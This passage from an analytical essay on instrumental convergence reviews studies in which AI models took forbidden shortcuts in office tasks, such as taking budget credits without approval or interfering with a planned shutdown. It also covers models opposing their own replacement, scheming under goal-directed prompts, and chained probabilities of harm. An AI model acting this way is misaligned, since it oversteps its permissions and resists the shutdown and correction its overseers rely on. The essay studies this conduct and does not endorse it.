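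Under the orthogonality thesis, a system could predict perfectly what people would condemn and still not care. GPT-4o's answer is better evidence that it understands the problem than that it would act on that understanding if it had real power. But understanding does remove one source of danger, because a system that wants to do what its operators mean is much safer if it can work out what they mean. Russell's machine harms people because its instruction leaves out something that any current chatbot would fill in.

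### What current models do

Another way to learn which goals training produces is to observe trained systems. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten AI models on seven realistic office tasks on a computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involved interfering with a planned shutdown. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times.

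The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. They took it in 4 of 210 runs of the standard version and in 37 of 210 runs when the official procedure could not succeed. Telling them the task was critical made no difference. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each.

When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs where it was useful and about 0.5% of runs where it was useless. This suggests that they often took it for instrumental reasons, because it helped, rather than out of habit. But it helped with the task the user had set, and the experiment kept that task much the same while varying the situation. The results therefore can't show that agents with many different final goals would converge on the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also draw this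 distinction.

Other explanations remain possible. Models may behave differently if they suspect a test, and although only 11 runs contained clear signs of this, a model might not mention its suspicion. The instructions may also have been unclear. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models working through maths problems sometimes prevented their own shutdown, even when told not to. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a later analysis found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour. In a small follow-up to their own study, the Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy.

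Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, report much higher rates from a different design. They gave 23 models 1,000 invented scenarios in which a company could replace its AI system with a candidate that scored slightly better on average. Each model considered every scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as the candidate. They counted self-preservation bias when a model opposed the replacement as the existing system but recommended it as the candidate. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%.

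A model might do this because it is playing its assigned role. The wording of the role matters. One Qwen3 model's rate fell from 76.6% to 48.3% when the prompt told it to put the company's utility above its personal interests, and to 32.1% when the prompt told it to accept replacement. As a control, Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge the scenarios as outsiders. These verdicts usually matched those given in the candidate role, which suggests that the inconsistency came mainly from the role of the existing system.

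A low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement either. In a version with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with lower scores. For the argument about danger, though, a machine that is too willing to be replaced is less worrying than one that is too unwilling.

Training can also raise or lower the rate. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points during its later training. They gave it the same 76 prompts each time, and another AI model judged whether its answers expressed reasoning such as a case for evading shutdown. The judge found such reasoning in 25.0% of answers after the model had learned from example answers, and in 38.2% after it had learned which of two answers people prefer. Developers then rewarded the model for solving problems with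 answers that a computer can check. The rate rose to 46.1% after 200 steps of this training and fell to 11.8% by the end.

The exact figures are unreliable, because a second AI judge agreed with the first only 69% of the time on average and 55% at the peak. The test also measured what the model wrote, not what it would do. But if the pattern is real, stopping the same training at a different point would have produced a model with a very different tendency, and nobody could have predicted that difference by counting possible goals.

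### What the rates can show about goals

The 1,680 runs are closer to ten draws from the distribution of produced goals than to 1,680, because the runs of a single model are repeated observations of one system. Even ten may be too many, since two models from the same company probably share much of their training. A model that took no shortcuts in 168 runs could still take them in up to about 1.8% of similar runs, if the runs are independent, and in any proportion of dissimilar runs.

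Each model may not have a single goal to find. An agent with fixed utilities and a clear preference would always make the same choice in the same situation. These models sometimes take a shortcut on one attempt and not on another, and small changes to the prompt can have large effects. Elstner, summarising a 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues, reports that models almost never schemed in four realistic settings, where the highest rate was 3%, but that prompts written to encourage goal-directedness could raise the rates sharply. Prompts taken from real products rarely did so. The goal of such a system may therefore come from the model and its instructions together. If so, the distribution of goals produced also depends on what users ask for.

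If we take behaviour as a guide to goals anyway, we can use the rates to estimate *K*. Suppose someone claims that 99% of goals, under an ignorance distribution, favour the shortcut in the standard version of the office tasks. The models avoided it in about 98% of those runs. If the claim is right, training must have made the other 1% of goals at least 98 times as likely. So either the claim is wrong about these situations, or training selects strongly for the exceptions.

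This is some reason to doubt that shares under an ignorance distribution carry over to current models, but it is a weaker reason to expect later ones to be safe, because the office tasks offered small gains. A model that wouldn't break a rule to save a budget might still break one to gain control of the world's computers.

### Multiplying the remaining steps

Suppose we knew that a system would probably have a favouring goal. For instance, if exceptions make up 1% of goals and *K* is 10, the bound guarantees a probability of at least 0.9. The system must still meet a situation that leads it to pursue the aim, and must then pursue it far enough to cause harm. Purely for illustration, let the probabilities of these two steps be 0.8 and 0.7.

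Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 have a favouring goal. Of those, 720 meet a situation that triggers the pursuit, and 504 of these carry the pursuit to harmful lengths. The probability of harm by this route is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5, even though each step was more likely than not. If the first figure were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the result would be about 0.45. If all three steps were equally probable, each would need a probability above about 0.79 to make harm by this route more likely than not.

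Each figure is conditional on the one before. The 0.7 applies only to systems that have a favouring goal and have met a situation that triggers it, and these systems may be more ruthless than average. We would get the wrong answer if we replaced the 0.7 with the share of all systems that would go to harmful lengths.

The result is also a probability for one system, and people may build many. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64%. If all 20 were copies with the same goal in the same situation, so that either all or none would cause a catastrophe, the chance would still be 5%.
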